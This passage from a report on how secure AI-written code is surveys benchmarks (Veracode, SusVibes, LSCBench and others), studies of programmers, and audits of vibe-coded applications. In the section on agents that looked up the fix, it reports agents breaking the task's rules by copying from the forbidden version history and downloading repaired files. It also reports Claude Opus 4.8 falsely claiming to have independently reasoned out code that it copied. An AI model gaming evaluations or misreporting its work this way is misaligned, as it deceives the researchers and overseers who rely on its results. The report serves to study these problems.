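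In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 59% and GPT-5 scored 70%. GPT-5.1 and 5.2 fell back to around GPT-4.1's level, according to Veracode's spring update. GPT-5.5 then scored 68%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70% and GPT-6-Sol 73%. OpenAI's best score on this test has therefore risen only three points since August 2025. The rise in the October average is consistent with other developers catching up to a level OpenAI had already reached, but confirming this would require the scores of all 18 models over time.

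### Model size

Veracode concluded in 2025 that larger models were no more secure than smaller ones. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 20 to 100 billion, and more than 100 billion all averaged about 51%. In July 2026 the large models averaged 53.3% and the small ones 51.1%, which Veracode described as essentially no effect. By October the figures were 55% and 51%, and Veracode reported an advantage for large models for the first time.

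These averages mix models from different companies and years, which could hide an effect of size. A fairer comparison uses a smaller and a larger model from the same developer and generation. The scores that Veracode published in October 2025 allow several:

| Smaller model | Pass rate | Larger model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 65% | GPT-5 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 52% | GPT-4.1 | 59% |
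| gpt-oss-20b | 57% | gpt-oss-120b | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 50% | Qwen3 Coder 480B | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | Claude Opus 4 | 50% |

The larger model did better in four of the six pairs, by five to eight points, but GPT-5 Mini beat the full GPT-5 by two points. Only the gpt-oss and Qwen names include a parameter count, so the size ranking in the other pairs is inferred from how the companies position their models. Size probably helps a little, but far less than the choice of developer, since the smallest GPT-5 model outscored every Claude, Gemini and Qwen model in that round.

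Training a model specifically for programming doesn't seem to help either. In July 2026, coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its final answer. In July 2026, these models averaged 56% in Veracode's test, compared with 51% for models without reasoning. Veracode suggests that the extra steps act as an internal code review, in which the model can detect and replace insecure lines.

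The most striking evidence for this comes from the GPT-5 family. The reasoning models GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored 70% and 72%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%. But OpenAI may have trained these models differently in other ways. Veracode offers a second explanation, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on security tasks. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5 include hacking challenges, and Veracode thinks the company probably tuned its models to do well on them.

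Other scores in the same round fit the second explanation better. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which does not reason, and o4 Mini, which does, two days apart in April 2025. Both scored 59%, as did o4 Mini High, which is o4 Mini set to reason for longer. If reasoning alone produced more secure code, o4 Mini High should have scored higher than at least one of the others. o4 Mini is a smaller model than GPT-4.1, which might have cancelled out a benefit from reasoning, but that would not explain why o4 Mini scored no higher when it reasoned for longer.

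A cleaner experiment would run one model on the same tasks with reasoning switched on and off, several times each, and report each weakness class separately. Reasoning could plausibly help a model replace a weak algorithm or an SQL command built by joining strings, because everything it needs is in the function. For log injection, a model can't work out where a variable's text came from if the prompt doesn't include that code, so the most it can do is add the protection anyway.

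## Rates for agents working in whole projects

A coding agent can see the whole project, unlike a model filling a gap in one of Veracode's functions, but it also has to write more code and fit it into a program that other people designed. Most researchers who test whether agents write secure code recreate situations in which real programmers made a security mistake. In the latest of these tests, the best agents write working code for most tasks, but code that both works and is secure for only a quarter to a little over a third of all tasks.

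### How SusVibes builds a task

SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, starts with flaws that programmers have already found and fixed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected over 20,000 such fixes from open-source projects, of which about 3,000 were in Python, and turned 200 of them into tasks. ("Vibe coding" means letting an agent write code with little supervision.)

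Suppose someone fixed a flaw in a project's password-checking function and added tests for it. The researchers take the version just before the fix, in which the function works but is insecure, and have an AI agent delete the function. A second agent writes a GitHub-style issue requesting the missing feature. It works from the insecure version, so it cannot reveal the fix. A third agent checks that the request accounts for every line of the repaired function, including the lines that fix the flaw. If some lines go beyond the request, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

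The functional tests come from the project as it was before the fix, and the programmers added the security tests with the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the insecure version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. So in every task, an agent can pass all the functional tests and still reproduce the original flaw. The agent can run the functional tests but never sees the security tests. Nobody tells it that this code once had a flaw, although the prompt includes a general reminder to consider security.

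The 200 tasks come from 108 projects and cover 77 weakness classes. The average project has 162,000 lines of code. The original programmers' solutions change 172 lines on average, about 30 of them for the security fix.

In the first results, SWE-agent, an open-source harness, running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code more often than any other agent. It solved 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of the tasks had a solution that was both working and secure. Of its 122 working solutions, 21 were secure and the other 83% were insecure.

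One of the insecure solutions was for Django, a popular web framework. The agent had to write the function that compares a typed password with the stored one. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake comparison anyway, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for such accounts, so an attacker could measure response times to work out which usernames exist and target those people with phishing. Ordinary functional tests would not detect the flaw, because both versions return the right answer.

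These tasks all come from places where human programmers had written insecure code, so the 83% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary features. Like the scenarios in the first Copilot study, the tasks were chosen because a mistake is likely. They are more realistic in one respect, because each flaw existed in a real project and someone thought it worth fixing.

### The same tasks in 2026

Endor Labs, a software security company, runs the SusVibes tasks on commercial agents and publishes the scores on a leaderboard called the Agent Security League. In Endor's white paper, also titled *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) first repeated four of the original SusVibes experiments and got rates of secure, working code within three percentage points of the published ones.

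Endor excludes 21 of the 200 tasks from its scores because their security tests are too strict. One test for Jinja, a tool that generates web pages, requires an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent blocked the attack being tested, and some others, but failed because it worded the message differently. The scores below therefore cover 179 tasks, except in the first row, which gives Zhao and colleagues' own result.

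| Date of run | Harness and model | Working | Secure and working | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 10.5% | 83% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
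| November 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

The best score for writing code that both works and is secure has roughly tripled in a year, while the best score on Veracode's short tasks has barely changed. Better general programming ability doesn't fully explain the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote working code equally often in the same harness, but more than twice as many of GPT-5.5's solutions were secure.

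Agents sometimes use the rest of the project to avoid a flaw. In a task from the home automation program Home Assistant, the agent had to make the error log available over the network. The original programmers had served it as a plain file, which anyone on the network could read without logging in. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 read the project's code for serving files, concluded that files served this way bypass the login check, and put the log behind a login. No other agent on the leaderboard had solved this task securely.

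Injection flaws are much harder to avoid in whole projects than on short tasks. The 13 combinations of harness and model that Endor had tested by March produced secure, working code on an average of 5.9% of the 70 injection tasks in SusVibes, while models pass more than 80% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks. The categories don't match exactly, because OWASP's injection group also includes cross-site scripting and other classes. The SusVibes tasks are also cases where an obvious defence had already failed. For example, a library called html-sanitizer removed dangerous code from web text and then converted unusual characters to standard ones. An attacker could write `<script>` in full-width characters, which the library treated as harmless and then converted into a working script tag. The fix was to convert the characters before removing dangerous code.

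Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that Fable 5.1 and Astra come from different companies and run in different harnesses, yet the percentages of their working solutions that were secure are within 1.4 points of each other. Haynes suggests that the limit may come more from the problem than from the models. Two models are weak evidence for this, and the percentage was very different for Fable 5.2, the next model Endor tested.

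The harness also affects these rates a lot. Endor Labs found that Claude Fable 5 had a secure-and-working rate of 29% in Cursor, ten percentage points higher than in Claude Code. Each rate in the table therefore applies to a model and harness together, and comparing two models in different harnesses partly compares the harnesses.

### Agents that looked up the fix

The SusVibes projects originally came with their full version history, which included the fix. Agents were told not to look at it, but many did. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 copied from the history in 163 of the 200 tasks. Its secure-and-working rate was 64% with the copied solutions and 1.5% without them. The three highest entries on SusVibes' public leaderboard had rates between 36% and 48%, and all three fell below 6% when Compagna removed the copied solutions.

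When Endor hid the history, some agents downloaded the repaired file from GitHub. A stricter prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that an automatic check would catch them, made this rare, but agents found other ways to get the solution. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 came across an installed copy of the finished library in the project folder. It wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", although its earlier steps contained no such reasoning, and then copied the missing function character for character.

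Researchers can prevent this kind of copying by deleting the history and cutting off the network, but these steps don't stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorized during training.

### Fixes recalled from training

The SusVibes projects and their fixes are public and often several years old, so many of them are probably in the models' training data. Recall of training data accounted for 137 of the 182 cases of cheating that Endor had confirmed by June 2026. The clearest signs of recall are details an agent could hardly invent, such as a long comment that matches one in the published fix word for word, a copied typo, or a CVE number for the flaw that wasn't in the task. Endor's software flags suspicious solutions, and a language model then judges each one.

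The benchmark is meant to estimate how secure an agent's code will be when it writes something new. Programmers should use good fixes they remember, but new code has no published fix to remember.

Endor counts a recalled solution as a failure and keeps the task in the denominator. This changes the scores considerably:

| Model in Claude Code | Confirmed cases | Working, recall counted | Working, recall removed | Secure and working, recall counted | Secure and working, recall removed |
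|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.0 | 40 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |
| Opus 5 | 38 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |

Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on security when recalled solutions are counted, but behind when they are excluded. Excluding them removed 33 of Opus 5's working solutions, of which 25 (76%) were secure, while only 44% of its remaining working solutions were secure. We would expect this if the model was remembering the repaired version.

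The effect is even larger for Fable 5.2. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor removed 63 recalled solutions. The scores in the title reflect the 116 working solutions that remained, of which 66 were secure.

Fable 5.2 scored 64.8%, down from 87.2% for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't show that it is worse at writing working code, because Endor counts recalled solutions as failures. If all 63 recalled solutions worked and belonged to scored tasks, Fable 5.2 would have produced working solutions for all 179 tasks (116 + 63). The true number is probably a little lower, since some of the 63 may belong to the 21 tasks that Endor excludes from its scores. Endor's scoring assumes that the model could not have solved a task without remembering the fix, but in many cases it probably could have.

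The insecure share fell from 57% for Fable 5.1 to 43% for Fable 5.2. This drop is hard to interpret because each share covers only the tasks that the model solved without detected recall, and those tasks differ between the two models.

Endor describes Fable 5.2 as "not more secure" in its headline because the two models' secure-and-working rates are nearly identical. This conclusion depends on how recalled tasks are scored. If we leave them out of the denominator as well as the numerator, Fable 5.1 has a secure, working solution for about 40% of the remaining tasks. The figure for Fable 5.2 is 57% (66 of 116) if all the recalled tasks were among those scored, and 48% (66 of 137) if as many as possible were among those excluded. By this measure Fable 5.2 looks clearly better. But a model may be most likely to recall the fixes for well-known flaws, so the remaining tasks could be easier or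 harder than average. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that neither model recalled.

Detection of recalled fixes is also imperfect. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 cases, the model seemed to recall the structure of the fix but wrote something different, so the verdict was a matter of judgement. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the software flagged 16 of Astra's solutions and the judge cleared all of them. Astra may have recalled none of the fixes, or it may have recalled some and written them differently, which is much harder to detect.

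### Noise between runs and Endor's commercial interest

Endor runs each agent once per task, so some of the difference between two scores is due to chance. To measure this, Compagna ran one agent ten times on 20 tasks. The share of tasks for which its code was both secure and working ranged from 25% to 35%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3.4 points.

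This figure overstates the noise in the full leaderboard because it comes from only 20 tasks, which deliberately included borderline cases, and luck averages out over more tasks. If results vary independently between tasks, the same behaviour would give a standard deviation of about 1.1 points over 179 tasks (3.4 × √(20/179)). Endor recommends allowing for two or three points. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is 3.3 points, or six tasks, and might disappear in a second run, but luck can't explain the rise from about 10% to 37%.

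Endor also revises its scores after publishing them. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) gave that model 23.5% in July, but Endor's September posts give it 20.1%. Fable 5.1's rate fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, a difference of one solution.

Endor has a commercial interest in these results because alarming scores help to sell its product AURI. The leaderboard page, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, advertises AURI as "the security harness your coding agent is missing". In November 2026 Endor Labs also announced a product integration with OpenAI, whose models it ranks, although Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, calls the leaderboard independent. Endor did not write the tasks or the security tests, though, which limits how much it could influence the results. Outsiders would most need to check its judgements about recall, because these lowered the scores of Anthropic's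 models by many points and OpenAI's by almost none.

Kadam ran SusVibes separately and found that frontier agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. In Endor's results, the rate is 50% for Fable 5.1, 48% for Astra and 28% for Fable 5.2, so the two sources broadly agree.

### BaxBench and new applications

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on building 28 new web back ends, the server-side parts of web applications, from specifications. Models have to build each one with a range of programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks in six languages. Kadam reports that BaxBench's exploits succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs.

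Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.1% on BaxBench, according to the leaderboard of 7 April 2026, but 8.4% on SusVibes when run in Claude Code. Compagna attributes the gap to the difference between building a service from scratch, as in BaxBench, and fitting a feature into a large existing project, as in SusVibes.

The choice of flaws probably matters at least as much. BaxBench covers 13 weakness classes, and a standard defence, such as query parameters, is often enough to prevent them. Every SusVibes task involves a mistake that the project's own programmers made. BaxBench is better evidence of how an agent will do on a typical new web service, while SusVibes is better evidence about subtle flaws in mature software.

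### Other tests built from real flaws

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise SusVibes for going back only to the version of the code just before a flaw was fixed. Programmers had usually introduced the flaw in an older version, while working on a different request. So SusVibes doesn't show what an agent would have done in the original programmer's place.

SecureVibeBench (called SecureAgentBench in an earlier version of the paper) recreates the moment when a flaw entered a project. Chen and colleagues started with 4,993 flaws in C and C++ projects. For each, they looked for the change that introduced it, then checked that a known attack failed before the change and succeeded afterwards. They could confirm the change for only 254 flaws, and the final benchmark has 105 tasks, all about memory safety.

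The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. To count as secure, a solution must resist the known attack and raise no new warnings from Semgrep. The Semgrep check can catch flaws that SusVibes misses, because SusVibes tests only for the historical flaw. But nearly half of Semgrep's alarms were wrong in Firouzi and Ghafari's experiment, so this check may reject some safe solutions.

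SecRepoBench tests a narrower task. Chen and colleagues explain that the model is given the whole project but fills in only one missing region of a single function, around where a vulnerability was fixed.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these tests, LSCBench, which has three tasks of different sizes for each of 150 real flaws. The agent fills in the missing functions, writes the affected files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project, typically a few thousand lines. It has no network access, and the researchers removed the version history.

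Wu and colleagues also had to replace many existing security tests. Some inspected the program's text instead of running it, so an agent could pass by adding the right comment. To check the replacements, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the insecure program as comments and made sure it still failed the tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Security check | Secure-and-working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
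| BaxBench | 392 | Six | Exploits against the running application | 56% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SusVibes | 200 | Python | Tests from the original fix | 37% (Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2) |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | C and C++ | Known attack and Semgrep | 24% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| LSCBench | 450 | Seven | Known attack on the running program | 25% (Claude Fable 5) |

The six agents in Wu and colleagues' experiment wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of secure, working code at 25.1%, fairly close to the 19.6% that Endor measured for Fable 5.0 in the same harness. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tests, but it ranked in the middle. The benchmark, LSCBench, may slightly overstate how often the models write secure code, because 115 of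 the 150 flaws are public and an agent can recall a fix even without network access.

Wu and colleagues found that agents' code was less likely to work on the larger of the three task sizes, but they found no matching drop in security. This suggests that having more to write did not make agents lose track of security. Agents did worst where the safe behaviour depended on a policy that the specification left out. An agent that avoided a flaw in one version of a task often introduced it in another, and even the best agent produced secure, working code at all three sizes for only 12% of the flaws.

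## Comparison with human programmers and evidence from published code

Every SusVibes task began with a mistake a human programmer made, so an agent that fails most of them might still write safer code than human programmers do. Researchers have compared assistants with people in three ways. Some give a model a task that a person has already done, some compare programmers with and without an assistant, and some find AI-written code in public projects and count its flaws. In the best-known experiment with programmers, from 2022, those with an assistant wrote less secure code, but two experiments from 2026 found no significant difference. The studies of public code found many flaws, but most give no comparable rate for human-written code.

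### Replaying human mistakes

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot on 153 places where C and C++ programmers had introduced a flaw that later received a CVE number. For each one, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything below them, then accepted Copilot's first suggestion.

Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the programmers' later fix in 39 (25%). The other 63 suggestions matched neither version, and the researchers did not check them for flaws. Copilot's vulnerability rate on these tasks could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 75%, assuming the suggestions that contained the fix had no other flaws.

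Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with human developers only in places where the humans had made a mistake, so the humans' error rate was necessarily 100%. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as the humans, but the selection alone could produce that result. If two programmers each make a certain mistake one time in ten, and the second is given only the places where the first made it, the second will get about 10% wrong and look ten times safer. A fair comparison would need a second group of people to complete the same code, or a sample that included places where the original programmers got it right.

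Copilot's training data may also have included some of this code. In 66 cases, its suggestion exactly matched the flawed or the fixed version. But Copilot had only the text above the gap, while the original programmer could consult the rest of the project.

Researchers have also compared complete programs written for the same assignment. Livshits describes a study in which Chong and colleagues compared C programs by GPT-4o with human-written ones. Static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to programming puzzles and 7.1% more in its versions of standard algorithms, often because the model had left out checks on input size. Differences this small could easily come from the detector; in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, the choice of detector determined whether the AI or the human programs came out worse. The result also depends on which human programs the researchers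 choose, since a published solution has usually had more readers than a first draft.

### Two early experiments with programmers

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 54 people, of whom 47 passed a screening question and finished the study. Two thirds of these 47 were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers had randomly assigned 33 of them to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The researchers analysed five short tasks:

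| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks. In the folder task, the assistant often suggested checking that a file's path started with the folder's name. This check does not stop a path that starts in the folder and then leads out of it. Participants who solved this task securely tended to already know the right method or find it on the web, and people with an assistant may have searched less.

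The statistical evidence from Perry and colleagues is weaker than their summary, in which they report that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code". When they pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it. But the 95% confidence interval implied by their figures runs from 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds without the assistant, so it just includes no effect (p = 0.056). In the same analysis of each task separately, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

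One of the single-task results also looks doubtful. The paper reports that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, a statistically significant difference. But its detailed breakdown of the answers implies that the control group's figure was 21%, or three people instead of one, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

Perry and colleagues also asked participants how secure they thought their answers were. The assisted group was more confident on average on every task. Participants whose encryption was insecure gave an average rating of 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, although the second figure comes from only two people. Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure answers, and 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

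*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in security between code written with and without an AI assistant. The researchers studied code from 58 people, nearly all students, who had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing who had written it. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe flaws in the assisted group and 2.09 in the control group, though the assisted group had slightly fewer per line of code.

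The researchers also tested whether assistance raised the number of severe flaws per line by more than 10%. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

The two studies could disagree for several reasons. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on one or two decisions, such as which cipher or library to use, so a participant who pasted in a complete answer also accepted its decisions. Sandoval and colleagues' assignment required many small checks on pointers and text lengths, which both the students and the model often forgot. Their assistant also suggested only a few lines at a time, so the students wrote about 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws. The programming language may matter too, since Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task.

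The two results may not conflict. Perry and colleagues' data are compatible with almost no effect, and Sandoval and colleagues' result comes from a single assignment in C. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their assistants used early Codex models that mostly continued whatever text they received.

### Controlled experiments from 2026

The results of the largest of these experiments slightly favour the assistant. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 189 developers to write the login and link-management parts of a small Python website. Excluding those who had not followed the rules on AI use left 159, mostly freelancers. A third of them used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and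 scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each type of flaw it avoided.

The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not significant (p = 0.077 for the three groups together), but the study was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The breakdown is more informative:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
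|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

(In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the visitor never intended.)

This resembles the pattern in Veracode's tests, where models do well on cryptography and SQL injection and badly on cross-site scripting. Gemini seems to have helped where a standard defence is always correct. But the developers working without AI also did badly on the last three flaws, which suggests that these are hard for people as well as models to avoid.

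Jost and colleagues scored only the 138 programs that worked. These came from 47 of the 53 people without AI, 41 people with free Gemini and 50 with paid Gemini. If free Gemini helped some developers less than others, the comparison may have left out its weakest users, which would make its average look better.

The researchers conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience, which did have a significant effect. In their model, about five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%. The estimated effect of paid Gemini was larger, at 54%, but much less certain, so the results don't show that experience matters more than the tool.

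*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional Java developers. Each completed one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account with permission. The researchers varied which task came with Copilot and which came first, so differences between the tasks or fatigue should not favour either condition.

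Copilot helped developers write working code, especially on the harder Gmail task, but it did not significantly improve security. All participants were told that security would be evaluated, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure, which partly supports Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence.

An earlier experiment with Copilot also had mixed results. According to Jost and colleagues, Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two C programming tasks and found that solutions written with Copilot were more secure on the harder task, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

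The newer experiments provide little evidence that an assistant makes programmers' code less secure, and some evidence that it helps with particular flaws. But GPT-4o and the Gemini versions in these studies are well behind the models at the top of Endor's leaderboard. Participants also wrote or at least assembled the code themselves. When an agent builds most of a project, the user has a different job, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well people do it.

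### How researchers identify AI-written code

Code in public projects rarely has a reliable label identifying who wrote it. According to *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), Fu and colleagues used regular expressions (text-search patterns) to find Python and JavaScript snippets on GitHub from Copilot and two similar tools. Mousavi and colleagues report that the study found security weaknesses in about 30% of the snippets, covering 43 weakness classes. In 2023, Majdinasab and colleagues put the figure at about 36%, probably from an earlier version of the study.

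Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports that 12.1% of them had at least one detectable weakness and that Python had the highest rates.

A text search can find AI-written code only if someone left a written trace of the tool. Most programmers who accept a completion or paste an answer from a chat probably leave none. Those who leave one may be unusually careful about documentation, or they may be beginners labelling code they don't understand. The label also doesn't show how much of the code a person changed afterwards.

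Coding agents leave more systematic traces. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for files that Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions, typically leave in a project. They found 74,800 projects. After removing tutorials, very small projects and other unsuitable cases, they searched each project's history for signs of AI authorship, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They kept the 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code.

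The 90% threshold makes it fairly certain that AI wrote the code, but it excludes projects in which a person rewrote a substantial part. These may well be the projects that were reviewed most carefully. The method also misses agents whose users turned off the co-author line, and it attributes a whole commit to the agent even if the user edited some of it by hand.

Missing labels also distort comparisons with "human" code. Suppose 20% of AI-written files and 10% of human-written files have a flaw, and half of the unlabelled files are AI-written. Then 15% of the unlabelled files will have a flaw, so the rate for AI code will look only a third higher than the rate for human code, when it is actually twice as high. As more programmers use AI without saying so, it becomes harder to find code that is known to be human-written. Code from before 2021 avoids this problem, but programmers then had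 different libraries and habits.

### Flaws in 200 vibe-coded applications

Deng and colleagues randomly chose 200 web applications from the 984 running on the public internet. Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, searched the code for flaws and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After an AI agent filtered these, two researchers examined each remaining case and counted it only if both considered it exploitable. This left 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity.

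Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications. OWASP's figure for the same category is just under 4%, but OWASP's data cover different software and rely on different detection methods. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. They did not audit any human-written applications, so the study shows that vibe-coded websites are often insecure, but not how much of this is due to AI. A beginner who built a similar website by hand in a week might make as many mistakes, or might never get it online.

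Some flaws come as much from how people build these applications as from the model. In one application, the login code contained a note to add a password check once the database had a column for passwords. Nobody added the check, and the live website logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. Human programmers leave such notes too, but a team with code review has a better chance of finding them before release. Half of the 9,041 projects went from first to last commit in about eight days or less, which leaves little time for review.

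### Rates per file, per commit and per application

Schreiber and Tippe's 12.1% is not directly comparable with the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found in their 2021 benchmark of Copilot, because many ordinary files have no place for the weaknesses the benchmark tests. If 30% of files had one such place, a model that made a mistake in 40% of those files would produce flaws in 12% of all files, so the same model could produce both rates.

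The measured rate also depends on whether a study counts files, commits or applications. If a project has 20 files and 40 commits, and two of those commits each introduced one flaw in a different file, then 10% of its files contain a flaw and 5% of its commits introduced one. A study that counts applications would record the project as vulnerable whether it had two flaws or fifty.

The share of applications with at least one flaw is especially hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues found about six flaws per application on average. If flaws were scattered at random, more than 99% of applications would have at least one at that average, and 95% would at half that average, so a programmer who made half as many mistakes would hardly look better. Asare and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Synopsys, which found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases, most of which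 must predate widespread AI coding. The 81% and the 91% come from different methods, but they show that a high rate of this kind is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

Counting CVEs avoids the choice of unit but provides no denominator. Researchers at Georgia Tech, for example, count CVEs traced to AI tools. Such a count can show that AI-written flaws have reached real software, but it will rise as people use AI more, even if the code gets safer. One CVE can also cover many applications. Deng and colleagues mention a single 2025 entry for Lovable that covers missing access rules in the databases behind the websites it generated. A flaw in one small company's website, however, usually gets no CVE number.

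### More code at the same flaw rate

Even if an assistant's code is as secure as a person's, it can increase the total number of flaws by helping people write more. Sandoval and colleagues' results show this clearly. The assisted group's compiling functions had 451 severe flaws in all, and the control group's had 290, a difference of 56%. Most of this came from the amount of code, since the assisted group got 204 functions to compile and the control group only 139:

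1.47 times as many functions × 1.06 times as many flaws per function = 1.56 times as many flaws

If the control group had kept working until every function compiled, most of the gap would probably have disappeared. Whether the extra flaws count against the assistant therefore depends on whether people would eventually have written the same code without it. Many vibe-coded applications would not exist without an assistant, because the people who made them couldn't have built them on their own.

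The vibe-coded applications show the same difference between a rate and a total:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.3 | 0.53 |
| More than 20,000 | 24 | 12.4 | 0.22 |

The largest applications had about a quarter as many flaws per line as the smallest, but almost six times as many in total. Their lower rate per line may be partly because large programs are harder to audit, or because a larger share of their code handles nothing sensitive.

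Kadam describes a study of established GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in these projects with changes in similar projects that didn't adopt Cursor. Development sped up considerably at first, but the speedup soon faded, while the rise in static analysis warnings persisted. Many of these warnings have nothing to do with security. Kadam also cites a study of AI-authored commits in thousands of projects, which found that a substantial share of the problems those commits had introduced were still present in the latest version.

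If a team wrote twice as much code, it would have to halve its flaws per line to keep the total number of flaws from growing. If an assistant reduced flaws per line by a third, the team would still have a third more flaws than before.

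## Insecure configuration and exposed secrets

Configuration flaws, such as the online shop's open debugging page, are settings that expose a program whose own code is sound. Some common cases are:

| Setting | Why it is convenient | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate checking switched off | Connections work even with a test certificate | Someone on the network can pose as the payment service and read card details |
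| Debug mode left on | Errors appear in full detail | Visitors who trigger an error see parts of the code and its settings |
| Storage open to the public | Pages can load files without a login | Anyone can download customers' files |
| Administrator rights for every component | Nothing fails for lack of permission | An attacker who breaks into one component controls the rest |
| Password written into the code | The program runs without extra setup | Anyone who can read the code can log in |

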